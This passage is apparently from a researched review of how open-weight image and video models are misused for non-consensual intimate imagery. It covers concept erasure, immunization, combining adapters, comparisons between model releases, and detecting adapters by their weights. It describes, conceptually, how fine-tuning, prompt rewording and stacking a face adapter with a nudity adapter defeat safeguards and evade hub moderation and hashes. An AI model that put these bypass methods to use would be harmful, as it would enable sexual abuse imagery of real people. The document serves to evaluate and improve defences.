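The conclusion is a little too broad, though. A cartoon cat has a simple and consistent appearance, and a model may need many more pictures to learn realistic naked bodies in any pose. So filtering out sexual material, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2, may make it harder to restore than this experiment suggests. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found that version 2.1 still produced some nudity in response to a standard set of test prompts despite the filtering,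 but in public use the filtered versions were much less popular for pornography than the first ones.

### Concept erasure

Erasure methods modify a model that can already depict the forbidden concept. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains the model so that a forbidden word steers the picture away from whatever it names. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), many later methods reuse ESD's training objective. Gandikota and colleagues also developed Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which requires no training. It calculates new values for the matrices that connect the prompt to the picture, so that the forbidden word produces something else.

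In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed the removal of one object from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD took three and a half hours and UCE took 1.4 seconds. They also measured each method's erasure rate, the share of test pictures in which a detector no longer found the erased thing. ESD's rate for nudity was only 68.5%, but their detector also counted bare feet, bellies and armpits as nudity. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) used other settings and found signs of nudity in 9.27% of the pictures from a model treated with an earlier method.

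A high erasure rate can also mean that a method removes too much. In the comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues, SAeUron removed Van Gogh's style from every picture, but it also removed the apples, cups, sofas, bicycles and dogs that the model was supposed to keep. Their own method, CeFlune, did less damage. When it erased five concepts at once instead of one at a time, its average erasure rate fell from 96% to 84%, and its rate for nudity fell to 65%.

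#### After harmless training

Most people who train adapters aren't trying to undo a model's safety measures, but *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed that they may do so by accident. The team erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained the model further on pictures of other celebrities, and checked how often a face classifier recognised the erased ones. They ran a similar test with self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, using a classifier for inappropriate pictures. The table gives the share of pictures that still showed the erased content for four of the seven erasure methods.

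| Erasure method | Celebrities, before further training | Celebrities, after | Unsafe content, before further training | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

UCE looks the most stable. It removed celebrities thoroughly, and the removal lasted. Its unsafe-content figures also hardly changed, but only because it had removed so little of that content to begin with.

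Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. Erasure changes the weights in certain directions, and if further training changes them even partly along the same directions, some of the erased content will return. Pictures of two film stars presumably depend on many of the same weights, so training on one can help restore the other.

Alam and colleagues tested eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training each protected model on ordinary captioned photographs. They defined robustness as

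R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the increase in harmful output after training. When they retrained the whole model, RECE, an extension of UCE, scored 0.98 and UCE scored 0.94. ESD scored 0.68, and the weakest method, Forget-Me-Not, scored 0.15.

These scores are difficult to interpret. The published formula gives 0.5 when nothing changes, so anything above 0.5 should mean that the model became safer. If Δ is in percentage points, as the team's separate safety score implies, even the weakest method's 0.15 represents an increase of less than two points, which doesn't fit well with the general collapse of safety the team describes. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the size of the differences, and the team recommends reading its overall benchmark score that way.

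LoRA training appeared to do less damage than retraining the whole model. With LoRA, ESD's score rose to 0.95, and six of the eleven methods did better while four did worse. But the LoRA runs went through the data one to three times, compared with ten to twenty for the full runs, so the shorter training may explain much of the difference.

*Haste Makes Waste?* points out that researchers have designed and tested most erasure methods on the first generation of Stable Diffusion. Results on newer models are therefore scarcer, but Alam and colleagues found a similar pattern on Stable Diffusion 3, where UCE scored 0.85 and ESD 0.56 after full retraining.

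#### After deliberate training

Someone who wants erased content back will train on that content, and this works much faster. Li, Liu and colleagues used six methods to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained a new LoRA on each erased model with pictures in that style. Each LoRA was trained for 100 steps with one picture per step, so on at most 100 pictures. CeFlune's erasure rate fell from 99% to zero. The rates for ESD, UCE and two other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn kept most of its effect, with its rate falling from 92% to 72.5%.

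UCE had held up well when people trained the model on harmless pictures, but it failed here. AdvUnlearn did best here, but its LoRA score in *SPQR*, 0.09, was the lowest. The two teams trained different parts of the model and looked for different content, which may explain why their results differ. A developer can't assume that a method that survives one test will survive the other.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reached a similar result with everyday objects. After light fine-tuning, models again produced high-quality images of objects that ESD and UCE had erased, and the paper concludes that such methods often change only a model's surface behaviour.

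Attacks that change only the wording of the prompt support this view. Li, Liu and colleagues tried one such attack on nine versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been modified to erase certain content, and on average it brought the content back in 52% of attempts. The prompts were all text, so the models must still have contained the visual information needed to generate it.

The tests therefore partly support the expected difference between missing and suppressed knowledge. Training on other celebrities brought back erased ones, but no amount of training on other cartoon characters would teach a model what Sprigatito looks like. The difference matters much less if a user has suitable pictures, because a short LoRA run overcame both kinds of protection.

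### Training a model to resist

Zheng and Yeh responded to this weakness in 2024 with IMMA, a method for "immunizing" a model before its release. The developer simulates a user trying to teach the model something forbidden, then adjusts the weights to make that training less effective. After many rounds, the model should be hard to train on the forbidden content but still easy to train on everything else.

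In practice IMMA also harmed other learning, according to Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*. Their own method alternates between two tasks. In one, the model practises on safe pictures so that it keeps its ordinary abilities. In the other, it trains on forbidden pictures to minimise

L = L_max + βL_noise

L_max is the usual training error with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes the model worse at drawing the forbidden content. L_max alone might leave information in the network's inner layers that later training could use to rebuild the ability. L_noise therefore pushes the signals in those layers towards random noise, and β sets the weight of this term.

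On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model treated with ESD regained Van Gogh's style within 100 training steps, while the GIFT model showed no sign of it until about step 600. After that, the GIFT model could imitate the training pictures but still couldn't paint a cat in Van Gogh's style when prompted. In a test with sexual content, it produced noise or failed pictures at each check up to step 2,500, but it could still learn a safe subject. When the team trained one LoRA on an ESD model and another on a GIFT model, only the ESD model recovered the erased content.

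These are the best results for any protection built into the weights, but the test was fairly easy. The sexual material was 40 pictures from one collection, half for the defence and half for the attack. The simulated abuser therefore used pictures very similar to those the model had trained against, whereas real users choose their own.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, examined what happens when they do. They tested IMMA, a newer method called CLAMP, and MIMA, which immunizes against several things at once, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with artists' styles. They used a protection score that Zheng and Yeh had introduced:

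score = 100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

U₀ measures how closely an unprotected model's pictures resemble the target style after training, and U₁ measures the same for the protected model. A score of zero means the protection made no difference, and a negative score means the protected model learned the style better than the unprotected one.

| Method | Training as the developer expected | Different training material | A different training setting |
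|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, five artists | 17.6 to 23.6 | −1.5 to 12.9 | 0.8 to 5.1 |
| CLAMP, five artists | 18.4 to 40.1 | 6.4 to 31.9 | 1.2 to 23.8 |
| MIMA, average of four groups | 20.8 | 8.2 | −5.3 |

Even unrelated pictures resemble each other to some degree, so a score of 20 doesn't mean the method stopped a fifth of attempts. But the score fell, often to nearly zero, whenever the user departed from the developer's simulation. CLAMP kept most of its effect for one artist, Kelly McKernan, when the training material changed.

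A developer could try to simulate more kinds of user. When the team immunized models against five wordings of the same request, though, the score still fell if the user chose a different one, from 15.2 to 4.4 for Thomas Kinkade. Users can keep trying new approaches against a defence that the developer had to settle on before release.

This study did not test GIFT, so its results don't show that GIFT would fail too. But GIFT also depends on the developer's choice of forbidden pictures, and it needs the same kind of test before anyone relies on it.

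### Why a private face is different

Generating nudity is a general ability. A developer knows in advance that people may misuse it, has plenty of examples and can at least try to remove it. A private woman's face, however, is new information that the base model probably never contained, so the developer had no images of her to filter from the training data and has no name to erase from the model.

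Creţu and colleagues tested this with three child actors who became famous only after the two collections had been assembled. They trained filtered and unfiltered models on a few photographs of each actor, which took 36 minutes per model, and generated pictures of the actors wearing glasses. Five raters found the actors no less recognisable in the pictures from the filtered models. Each model produced only ten pictures per actor, so the test could have missed a modest difference, but it found no evidence that the filter helped.

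Resistance training has the same limitation. To immunize a model against one woman's face, the developer would need her photographs before release, along with everybody else's. A model that couldn't learn any new face would be safer, but it would be useless to people who want portraits of themselves. IMMA's side effects suggest it might also be worse at learning other things.

Celebrities are partly an exception because the base model may already be able to depict them. Erasing an actress's name from the model can stop people from generating images of her with a prompt alone, at least until somebody publishes a likeness adapter.

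Protections in the base model can do little to stop a user from adding a private person's face, but they can make it harder to generate nude images of that person. If the model can't draw nudity, a likeness adapter trained on photographs of someone clothed should produce pictures of them clothed, and an abuser will need something else to supply the nudity.

### Two files that pass review separately

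A second adapter can supply it. When a user loads two LoRAs, the software adds both corrections to the same matrix, each at its own strength s:

W' = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Suppose B₁A₁ comes from a likeness adapter trained on a woman's clothed portraits, and B₂A₂ comes from an adapter that generates images of naked adults who don't exist.

A moderator testing the likeness adapter runs the model with W + s₁B₁A₁ and sees ordinary portraits, while a moderator testing the other adapter runs it with W + s₂B₂A₂ and sees nudes of no identifiable person. Both files pass on a hub that allows non-sexual likenesses and lawful adult content. But neither moderator has tested the model with both corrections applied, which is how the abuser runs it.

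The two uploaders don't need to know each other or plan anything. Their files only have to fit the same base model, because each layer of the network then applies both corrections to whatever signal x it receives:

W'x = Wx + s₁B₁A₁x + s₂B₂A₂x

The network performs nonlinear operations between the matrices, so the effects of two adapters on the finished picture don't simply add up, and the adapters can spoil each other's results. A moderator therefore can't work out what a pair will do by looking at pictures made with each file separately.

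Testing every pair isn't practical either. A hub with 34,000 likeness adapters and 1,000 nudity adapters would have 34 million pairs to check, before counting combinations of three or more. A hub that runs the model has a much easier job because it only has to check the combinations users choose. A hub that only offers downloads has to decide about each file separately, and the safest rule for likeness adapters is to judge them by whose face they contain, as Civitai has done since May 2025.

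If a developer erased nudity from a model after training, W is W₀ + E, where W₀ is the original matrix and E is the change from erasure. An adapter can outweigh E for the relevant prompts without removing E from the file.

Some researchers put the safety change in a separate LoRA. *TRACE* (2025) describes an erasure adapter that can be applied when needed or merged permanently into the weights. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) suggests detaching such a safety adapter while a model learns something new and reattaching it afterwards, so that the new training can't weaken it. A separate adapter could suit a hub that trains and runs models on its own servers, since the hub would control which adapters are attached. But someone who has downloaded the model can leave the safety adapter off.

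No published controlled test seems to have attached both a likeness adapter and a nudity adapter from a hub to a protected model. The test with the child actors comes closest, since it combined a new face with something the model had already learned. Most of the other experiments trained a new adapter on the protected model instead of attaching one already in circulation. A team could run such a test with an invented face to avoid making non-consensual intimate imagery.

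### Skilled testers and ordinary users

Developers can object that these experiments exaggerate the danger, because the people who ran them understand how the protections work, have good hardware and can tell whether training is succeeding. A teenager with a classmate's photograph usually has none of these advantages. Kamachee and colleagues stress that many people who make NCII are minors, and argue that imperfect barriers still reduce harm. They compare the problem with online piracy, where one study concluded that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%.

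The objection is reasonable when each user has to defeat the protection alone, but with adapters, one skilled person can do the training and publish the result for everybody else to load from a menu. The objection also doesn't apply to the harmless-training experiments, which involve no attacker.

This reply is stronger for nudity than for faces. A single uploaded adapter that restores nudity can undo the developer's work for every user of that base model, whoever they want to depict. An adapter of a private woman's face is useful only to people interested in her, and somebody who has her photographs must first make it. Newer image editors accept a photograph directly, so they don't need a face adapter, which makes the model's ability to draw nudity more important.

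How much a protected base model helps therefore depends partly on the hubs. If hubs refuse adapters that restore what a developer removed, a casual user has to find one elsewhere or learn to train one. If hubs host them as ordinary adult content, that user needs only one extra download to get around the protection. Refusing these adapters would also affect people who make images of invented adults, and hubs would have to know what each developer had removed.

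Developers could at least report how their models behave after this kind of training. Kamachee and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models, and none mentioned a safety evaluation after fine-tuning.

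## Comparing what happened to different base models after release

Laboratory tests can show what a determined person can do to one model, but people who make NCII can choose among many. If they avoid the better-protected ones, a developer's safeguards may do some good even though anyone with suitable pictures could undo them. To find out whether they do, researchers have compared what people did with different base models after release. Most of this evidence comes from Kamachee and colleagues.

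They describe a supply chain in which hubs pass a developer's model to hobbyists, who may modify and upload it several times before it reaches nudification apps or people who make NCII at home. They call developers and hubs the critical bottlenecks because a few of them supply everyone else.

### Ten families of video model

In October 2025 the team searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the past month and grouped them into ten families. It then looked for places to measure their use among more than fifty websites, apps and chat servers, but only a few let visitors count results by model. The team chose Civitai, an archive of Civitai's files, and six Reddit communities, three of which are for sexual material.

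On Reddit, the researchers searched for each family's name. On Civitai and the archive, they counted models with the mature-content filter off and then on, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. They also counted finished videos on Civitai, using three explicit search words to find the sexual ones. For each family they then calculated

ratio = share of sexual results / share of ordinary results

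A ratio above 1 means the family is more popular for sexual material than for everything else. The table gives the ordinary share first and the sexual share second for five of the ten families.

| Family and developer | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 16%, 40% | 41%, 62% | 91%, 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24%, 46% | 9%, 8% | No figure |
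| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 9%, 6% | 24%, 16% | 3%, 5% |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 11%, 0.5% | 3%, 6% | 6%, 1% |
| Mochi 1 (Genmo) | 4%, 0.2% | 14%, 0.7% | No figure |

Wan accounted for 94% of sexual videos but also 91% of ordinary ones, so the first figure is weak evidence that people making sexual videos preferred it. The other two measures, with ratios of 1.5 for models and 2.5 on Reddit, are better evidence of a preference.

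Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use the first four families in the table disproportionately for sexual content, but only Wan has a ratio above 1 on every measure. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each exceed 1 on one measure out of three, which is weak evidence. The search terms were also crude. For example, "Mochi" is also a rice cake, so some of its ordinary results may have been unrelated to the model.

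### Sexual content as a stand-in for NCII

Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual material because searching for NCII itself raises legal and ethical problems. They acknowledge that much sexual material shows invented adults or cartoon characters, though they saw no sign that people used any of the ten video model families mainly for cartoons.

Cui and colleagues checked this more directly. They identified 24,105 items of synthetic NCII on 4chan's Adult Requests board from six weeks in early 2026, and used a commercial detector to guess which model had made them. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, the second most common. It attributed about 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux.

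Sexual content therefore correctly indicated which model family led, but it was misleading about Stable Video Diffusion. That family had the largest share of sexual results on Reddit, yet it made at most 7.3% of the videos on the board. Its users may have moved to Wan in the intervening months, or people on Reddit may have discussed it more than they used it. The detector could also have made mistakes, and Cui and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

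### DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1 and Grok

Kamachee and colleagues see a precedent in what happened to image generators in 2022. OpenAI filtered explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2's training data, had outside experts test the model, made users register with a verified email address, and ran checks on its servers. Stability AI ran a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion 1, but doesn't seem to have asked the testers to look for NCII risks.

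No one is known to have used DALL-E 2 for NCII on a large scale. A commercial market for synthetic NCII grew quickly after Stable Diffusion's release. The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. The main American hotline for child sexual exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, although these reports also covered things such as grooming guides.

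DALL-E 2 was both closed and filtered, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered. Grok helps separate the two because it is closed, but its developer, xAI, deliberately allows some sexual content. In late December 2025, users began using its image editor to sexualise photographs of women and girls. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour, and Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million over eleven days, including 23,000 of children. Many of these pictures were probably milder than those on the 4chan board, but there were far more of them. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) add in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that people have also used ChatGPT and Gemini to reduce women's clothing to bikinis.

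Stable Diffusion 2 provides the remaining combination, since Stability AI released its weights but filtered its training data.

| | Sexual content restricted | Sexual content allowed or barely restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | DALL-E 2: no known NCII on a large scale | Grok: 7,751 sexualised images in an hour |
| Open weights | Stable Diffusion 2: 186 sexual models on Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1: 37,075 sexual models on Civitai |

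The table suggests that restrictions matter at least as much as closed weights. However, it contains only one model of each kind, and Stable Diffusion 2 had problems besides its filter.

### Why users rejected Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained the model with a new text encoder on a subset of the LAION-5B web collection, after removing adult content with an automatic filter. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model couldn't safely contain both children and sexual material, so one had to be removed. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that he also reminded critics they could train sexual content back in.

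Users accused the company of censorship. One, quoted by Creative Bloq, told the others not to worry because they would soon be able to make nude pictures of their favourite celebrities again. That hardly happened with version 2. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images with three explicit words, they found at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2. They also found 199 times as many sexual models for version 1 as for version 2.

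They present this as a success for data filtering. But hobbyists made far fewer models of every kind for version 2. The paper gives the number of sexual models for every ordinary one as 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2, which makes it possible to split the difference into two parts:

S₁ / S₂ = (O₁ / O₂) × (r₁ / r₂)

199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

S is the number of sexual models, O is the number of ordinary models, r is S divided by O, and the subscripts refer to the two versions. Version 1 had about 81 times as many ordinary models, so most of the gap in sexual models comes from version 2's general unpopularity. Only the factor of 2.45 reflects a shift away from sexual content. Even so, about one in six of the models people made for version 2 was sexual.

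The filter probably also caused some of version 2's general unpopularity. Stability AI admits in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Version 2 was therefore worse for portraits as well as for pornography. Within weeks the company had loosened the filter and trained the model further. A more accurate filter might have kept the ordinary users, but more people would then have worked on the model, including some who wanted to add nudity.

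The new text encoder gave people who wanted fantasy art in a famous illustrator's style a reason to stay with version 1 that was unrelated to nudity. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reports that it became harder to make pictures of celebrities or imitate particular artists. Mostaque attributed this to the encoder rather than to any filtering of artists' work. OpenAI had trained the old encoder on data that included many celebrities and artists, and the new one's training data had far fewer.

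### Filtered models that people adapted anyway

Stable Diffusion XL came out in July 2023. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, said that Stability AI had filtered adult content from its training data too, and that this had made it worse at drawing bodies. Hobbyists still retrained it into new general-purpose models, including Pony and Illustrious, which other people now use as base models. If Maier was right, filtering alone does not explain why version 2 fared worse.

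Wang and colleagues identified the base model for 22,135 of the policy-breaking models in their survey of eight hubs, and 64% of these used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) or one of its descendants. Many must generate cartoons, since Pony, an SDXL descendant, specialises in them. But SDXL was also the most common source of the celebrity NCII that Cui and colleagues found. Filtering evidently didn't prevent this misuse of SDXL, because people liked the model enough to retrain it.

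The history of Stable Diffusion 3, released in June 2024, is harder to interpret. Its developers had again filtered out explicit pictures, and users complained about mangled bodies. But 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reports that Civitai temporarily banned the model within a week of its release because it feared the licence would give Stability AI power over its users' work. Wang and colleagues found only 11 policy-breaking models for the later version 3.5. The filter, the licence and the model's poor reputation could all have contributed to that low number.

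### What developers say they have done

If safeguards reduce abuse, model families with better safeguards should have lower ratios of sexual to ordinary use. Kamachee and colleagues tried to establish which safeguards each of the ten video developers had used, but the developers had published little about them. Four technical reports mentioned filtering the training data, each in less than a paragraph. Only Nvidia's report on its Cosmos models gave any detail about safety measures applied after the main training. Five licences mentioned NCII. The team wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply, which confirmed some filtering and testing but gave no quantities.

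The reported safeguards match the Reddit results only loosely. Developers reported filtering for Mochi 1, CogVideoX and Cosmos, which all had ratios below 0.1. But Alibaba also reported scoring all of Wan's training data for sexual content and filtering out what was inappropriate, and Wan had the highest ratio of all. LTX-Video and SeedVR2 had very low ratios even though their developers reported no safeguards. A model's purpose may matter more. Nvidia built Cosmos for robotics and similar uses, and SeedVR2 restores existing video, so neither is an obvious choice for making pornography.

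Developers of image models have disclosed just as little. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked technical reports for five kinds of safeguard, including resistance to harmful retraining and tests of the model after such retraining. The report on Stable Diffusion 1 mentioned none of them. The only report available for a Flux model had one to three sentences on filtering training data and nothing on the other four safeguards. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may have used safeguards without reporting them. Black Forest Labs has since published much more about FLUX.2, although its evaluation didn't include adapters.

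Wang and colleagues found 116 policy-breaking models for FLUX.2 by the end of May 2026, compared with 1,844 for FLUX.1 and 830 for Z-Image, another recent model. But FLUX.1 had been available much longer, and the survey didn't count ordinary models. Without that count, nobody can tell whether people avoided FLUX.2 for sexual content or just used it less. The same problem applies to Stable Diffusion 2.

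### The friction argument

Kamachee and colleagues don't claim that a developer can make abuse impossible. They argue that it can make abuse harder, and that this is worth doing:

1. People who make NCII mostly use a few capable models.
2. Safeguards make those models harder to adapt for abuse.
3. When adapting a model is harder, fewer people make NCII.
4. Developers' choices therefore affect how much NCII people make.

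Good evidence shows that use is concentrated. Two-thirds of the videos on the 4chan board were made with Wan, and Illustrious, Pony and the early Stable Diffusion models account for 79% of the policy-breaking models whose base Wang and colleagues could identify. People may have chosen Wan for its quality, as its share of ordinary videos suggests, rather than for its weak safeguards. That would support the argument, because whoever makes the best open model would then have the most influence over abuse. Pony and Illustrious fit the argument less well, since the people who retrained them made their own decisions about sexual content after Stability AI had made its choices.

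Safeguards make adaptation harder, but often only for the first person to do it, as the laboratory tests suggested. When undoing a safeguard takes a lot of training, users can share the cost. In December 2022 a group called Unstable Diffusion set out to train an unrestricted model on 75 million pictures. Game World Observer reports that it raised over $56,000 from 867 backers, about $65 each, before Kickstarter suspended the campaign. The group wanted more than nudity, so the sum isn't the cost of undoing a filter alone, but a hobby community could evidently afford a large training run.

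The claim that making NCII harder to produce reduces abuse has the least direct support. Kamachee and colleagues rely mainly on the comparison with online piracy, and nobody has measured how many people give up making NCII when a model makes it difficult. People could also use an older model instead. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 were still the base for 4,812 of the policy-breaking models in May 2026, and nearly all of those presumably used version 1.

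Kamachee and colleagues reply that early choices have lasting effects, so developers shouldn't treat past releases as an excuse. They note that researchers found CSAM in LAION-5B in December 2023 and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. This is a good reason to be careful before the first release of a new kind of model. It also implies that later safeguards can't reduce abuse much below what existing models allow. Such safeguards could still keep abusers from getting more realistic pictures or longer videos, but the benefit would be limited, since Ding and colleagues note that even the cruder face-swaps of the 2010s did victims serious harm.

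Making a base model harder to adapt also fails to stop many of the people it is meant to stop. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate doesn't need to adapt a model if an app will make the image for as little as six cents, the lowest price that Cui and colleagues cite. The app's operator adapts the model once and has a financial reason to keep trying. Ding and colleagues list eleven kinds of technology that support NCII, including search engines, app stores and payment processors. Those services probably put more obstacles in this teenager's way than the model's training data does.

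The conclusion therefore holds better for developers as a group than for any one of them. If Alibaba had protected Wan well, some users would probably have turned to HunyuanVideo. A developer that acts alone may also lose its ordinary users, as Stability AI did with version 2. After the dispute over version 3, Civitai and two other parties announced a project to develop openly licensed models of their own. Regulation could make restraint less of a disadvantage by applying it to competitors too. An Arkansas law of April 2025, for example, lets the state's attorney general sue a developer whose image generator lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make a deepfake.

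### The case for open release

Open weights let people study and adapt a model without the developer's permission, and they keep a few companies from controlling the technology. The laboratory tests of concept erasure also depended on them. Kamachee and colleagues accept these benefits and don't propose banning powerful open models. They also accept that adults may have legitimate uses for models that produce sexual content.

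Supporters of open release add that critics should measure only the harm it causes beyond what people could already do with closed models and older software. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies this test to the Graphika report that supplied the figure of 24 million visitors. It finds that the report links the growth of NCII services to open models without comparing the risk with that from closed models or tools such as Photoshop. The 4chan data partly fill this gap by showing that open models produced most of the videos there. They can't show how many of the people who made those videos would otherwise have used Grok or a face-swapping program.

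A staged release would give developers some of the missing evidence. A company could first let people use a new model on its servers, then let them train adapters there, and publish the weights only after seeing what users made. Kamachee and colleagues recommend this approach, but none of the ten video developers reported using it. It would be harder for a university group or a small company, which may not be able to afford the servers. A large developer would have less excuse for skipping these stages, and it could count the ordinary adapters as well as the sexual ones.

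## Identifying an adapter and tracing where it came from

Somebody has to work out what each adapter does before a developer can count the sexual ones made for its model or a hub can refuse them. Suppose a man trains a LoRA on photographs of a colleague and uploads it as "Test model", with a one-line description and a preview picture of a clothed woman. To find out what the file does, the hub can read what he declared, compare the file with files it has removed, analyse the weights, or run the adapter. Months later the colleague may find a fake nude of herself and want to know which file produced it.

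### What the uploader declares

Declared information comes from the model card (the page describing the file), the tags, and the metadata, a header that training software writes into the file. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute collected this information for 63,288 image LoRAs on one large hub. Only 21% of the files had a detailed training header, with the learning rate, information about the training pictures, and the frequency of each trigger word (a word that activates what the adapter learned). Another 45% came from a program that recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word.

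Trigger words are often no help in identifying an adapter. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined 100,200 LoRAs on Civitai and found that most listed no trigger word and some listed made-up words.

The base model is easier to check, because a LoRA's matrices have to fit those of the model it alters. The shapes of the matrices show whether an adapter was made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Flux, but not whether it was made for Stable Diffusion XL or a descendant such as Pony, which has the same architecture.

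Africa and colleagues also looked for signs of concealment, such as an adapter that behaves normally until the user types a rare word. Of the 13,224 adapters with detailed headers, 12.4% had a rare trigger word, which is normal for likeness training. Only 22 had both a rare trigger word and extra training that keeps the adapter's ordinary behaviour unremarkable. Crude concealment therefore seems rare, but uploaders can edit or delete the header, so these figures mostly describe people who didn't try to hide anything. The adapter called "Test model" might have a header that includes the colleague's name, or it might have no header.

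### Hashes

A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. A hub can therefore check an upload against the hashes of removed files almost instantly, with practically no false matches. Thorn reported in July 2024 that Civitai kept an internal hash database to stop users from re-uploading models it had removed for breaking its child-safety rules. Another company in Thorn's programme blocks models on a list that Thorn maintains. Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* counts hundreds of removed models built to create child abuse imagery, but gives no figure for how many hash matching caught.

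The same sensitivity that prevents false matches makes these hashes miss altered copies. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, point out in *Position* that the hashes detect exact replicas but not minor modifications. The hash normally covers the header as well as the weights, so a re-saved copy can have a new hash even though it produces the same images. Hashing only the weights would solve that problem, but saving the weights at lower precision would still change the hash.

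A photograph's perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Kale and colleagues say researchers still need to develop an equivalent for models. No hash would help with "Test model", because nobody has removed it before.

### Reading the weights

An adapter has to contain what it learned, whatever its page claims. Africa and colleagues looked for this in the correction BA that a LoRA adds to each matrix. Linear algebra can split any such correction into simple parts:

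BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In each part, v is the incoming signal that the correction responds to, u is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output, and σ is how strongly it pushes. The team kept only u₁, the direction from the strongest part, for each of 16 matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, joined these into a list of 12,480 numbers, and trained a simple classifier on such lists. Changing an adapter's strength alters σ, and changing its trigger word should mostly alter v, so u₁ should stay largely the same in both cases.

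Because the team could not lawfully train adapters on CSAM, it used apparent age as a substitute and trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random file of the right kind above a random file of another kind, was 0.993. Guessing scores 0.5. On 957 adapters covering seven subjects, from faces to birds and textures, the score was 0.976. Rescaling the weights or rounding them to 4 bits hardly affected the age score. When adapters produced an age group only in response to a trigger word, the average score fell to 0.83, though it was still 0.96 for children.

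These adapters were simpler than those on a hub, since each had learned only one concept. The method also needs a separate classifier for each base model, and the team didn't test it on adapters that change only the text encoder. The team withheld the details of two other evasion techniques that had worked moderately well.

An adapter's weights also contain information about individual faces. *W2T* (2026) used a linear classifier to predict the facial features in an adapter's training pictures, and *Adapters as Data* (2026) encoded adapters of particular faces using only their weights. But a hub would need something of the colleague's to compare the weights with in order to recognise her.

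A more practical use may be to compare uploads with files the hub has already removed. Because u₁ barely changes when somebody rescales or rounds an adapter, it could serve as an approximate fingerprint, which ordinary hashes can't provide. Africa and colleagues found that an adapter's nearest neighbour by this measure had the same kind of subject 90% of the time. But recognising copies is a different task, and they did not measure how often two unrelated adapters of similar women would match.

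### Probing without making a picture

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, run the adapter but stop before there is a picture. They attach it to the base model, feed in random noise without a meaningful prompt, and record the signals in the network's inner layers:

Φ = (1/m) × [h(ν₁) + h(ν₂) + … + h(νₘ)]

Each ν is a sample of noise, h(ν) is the inner signal averaged over the denoising steps, and m is the number of samples. A classifier then uses Φ to predict what the adapter specialises in.

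Probing takes more computing than reading the weights, but it did not rely on adapter size as a shortcut. On Civitai's LoRAs for Stable Diffusion XL, a classifier trained on raw weights separated sexual from ordinary adapters about as well as probing did (0.920 versus 0.924). Sexual adapters tended to have a higher rank and larger corrections, and the classifier had partly learned to detect size. Rescaling every adapter to the same size lowered the raw-weight score to 0.832 and slightly raised the probing score.

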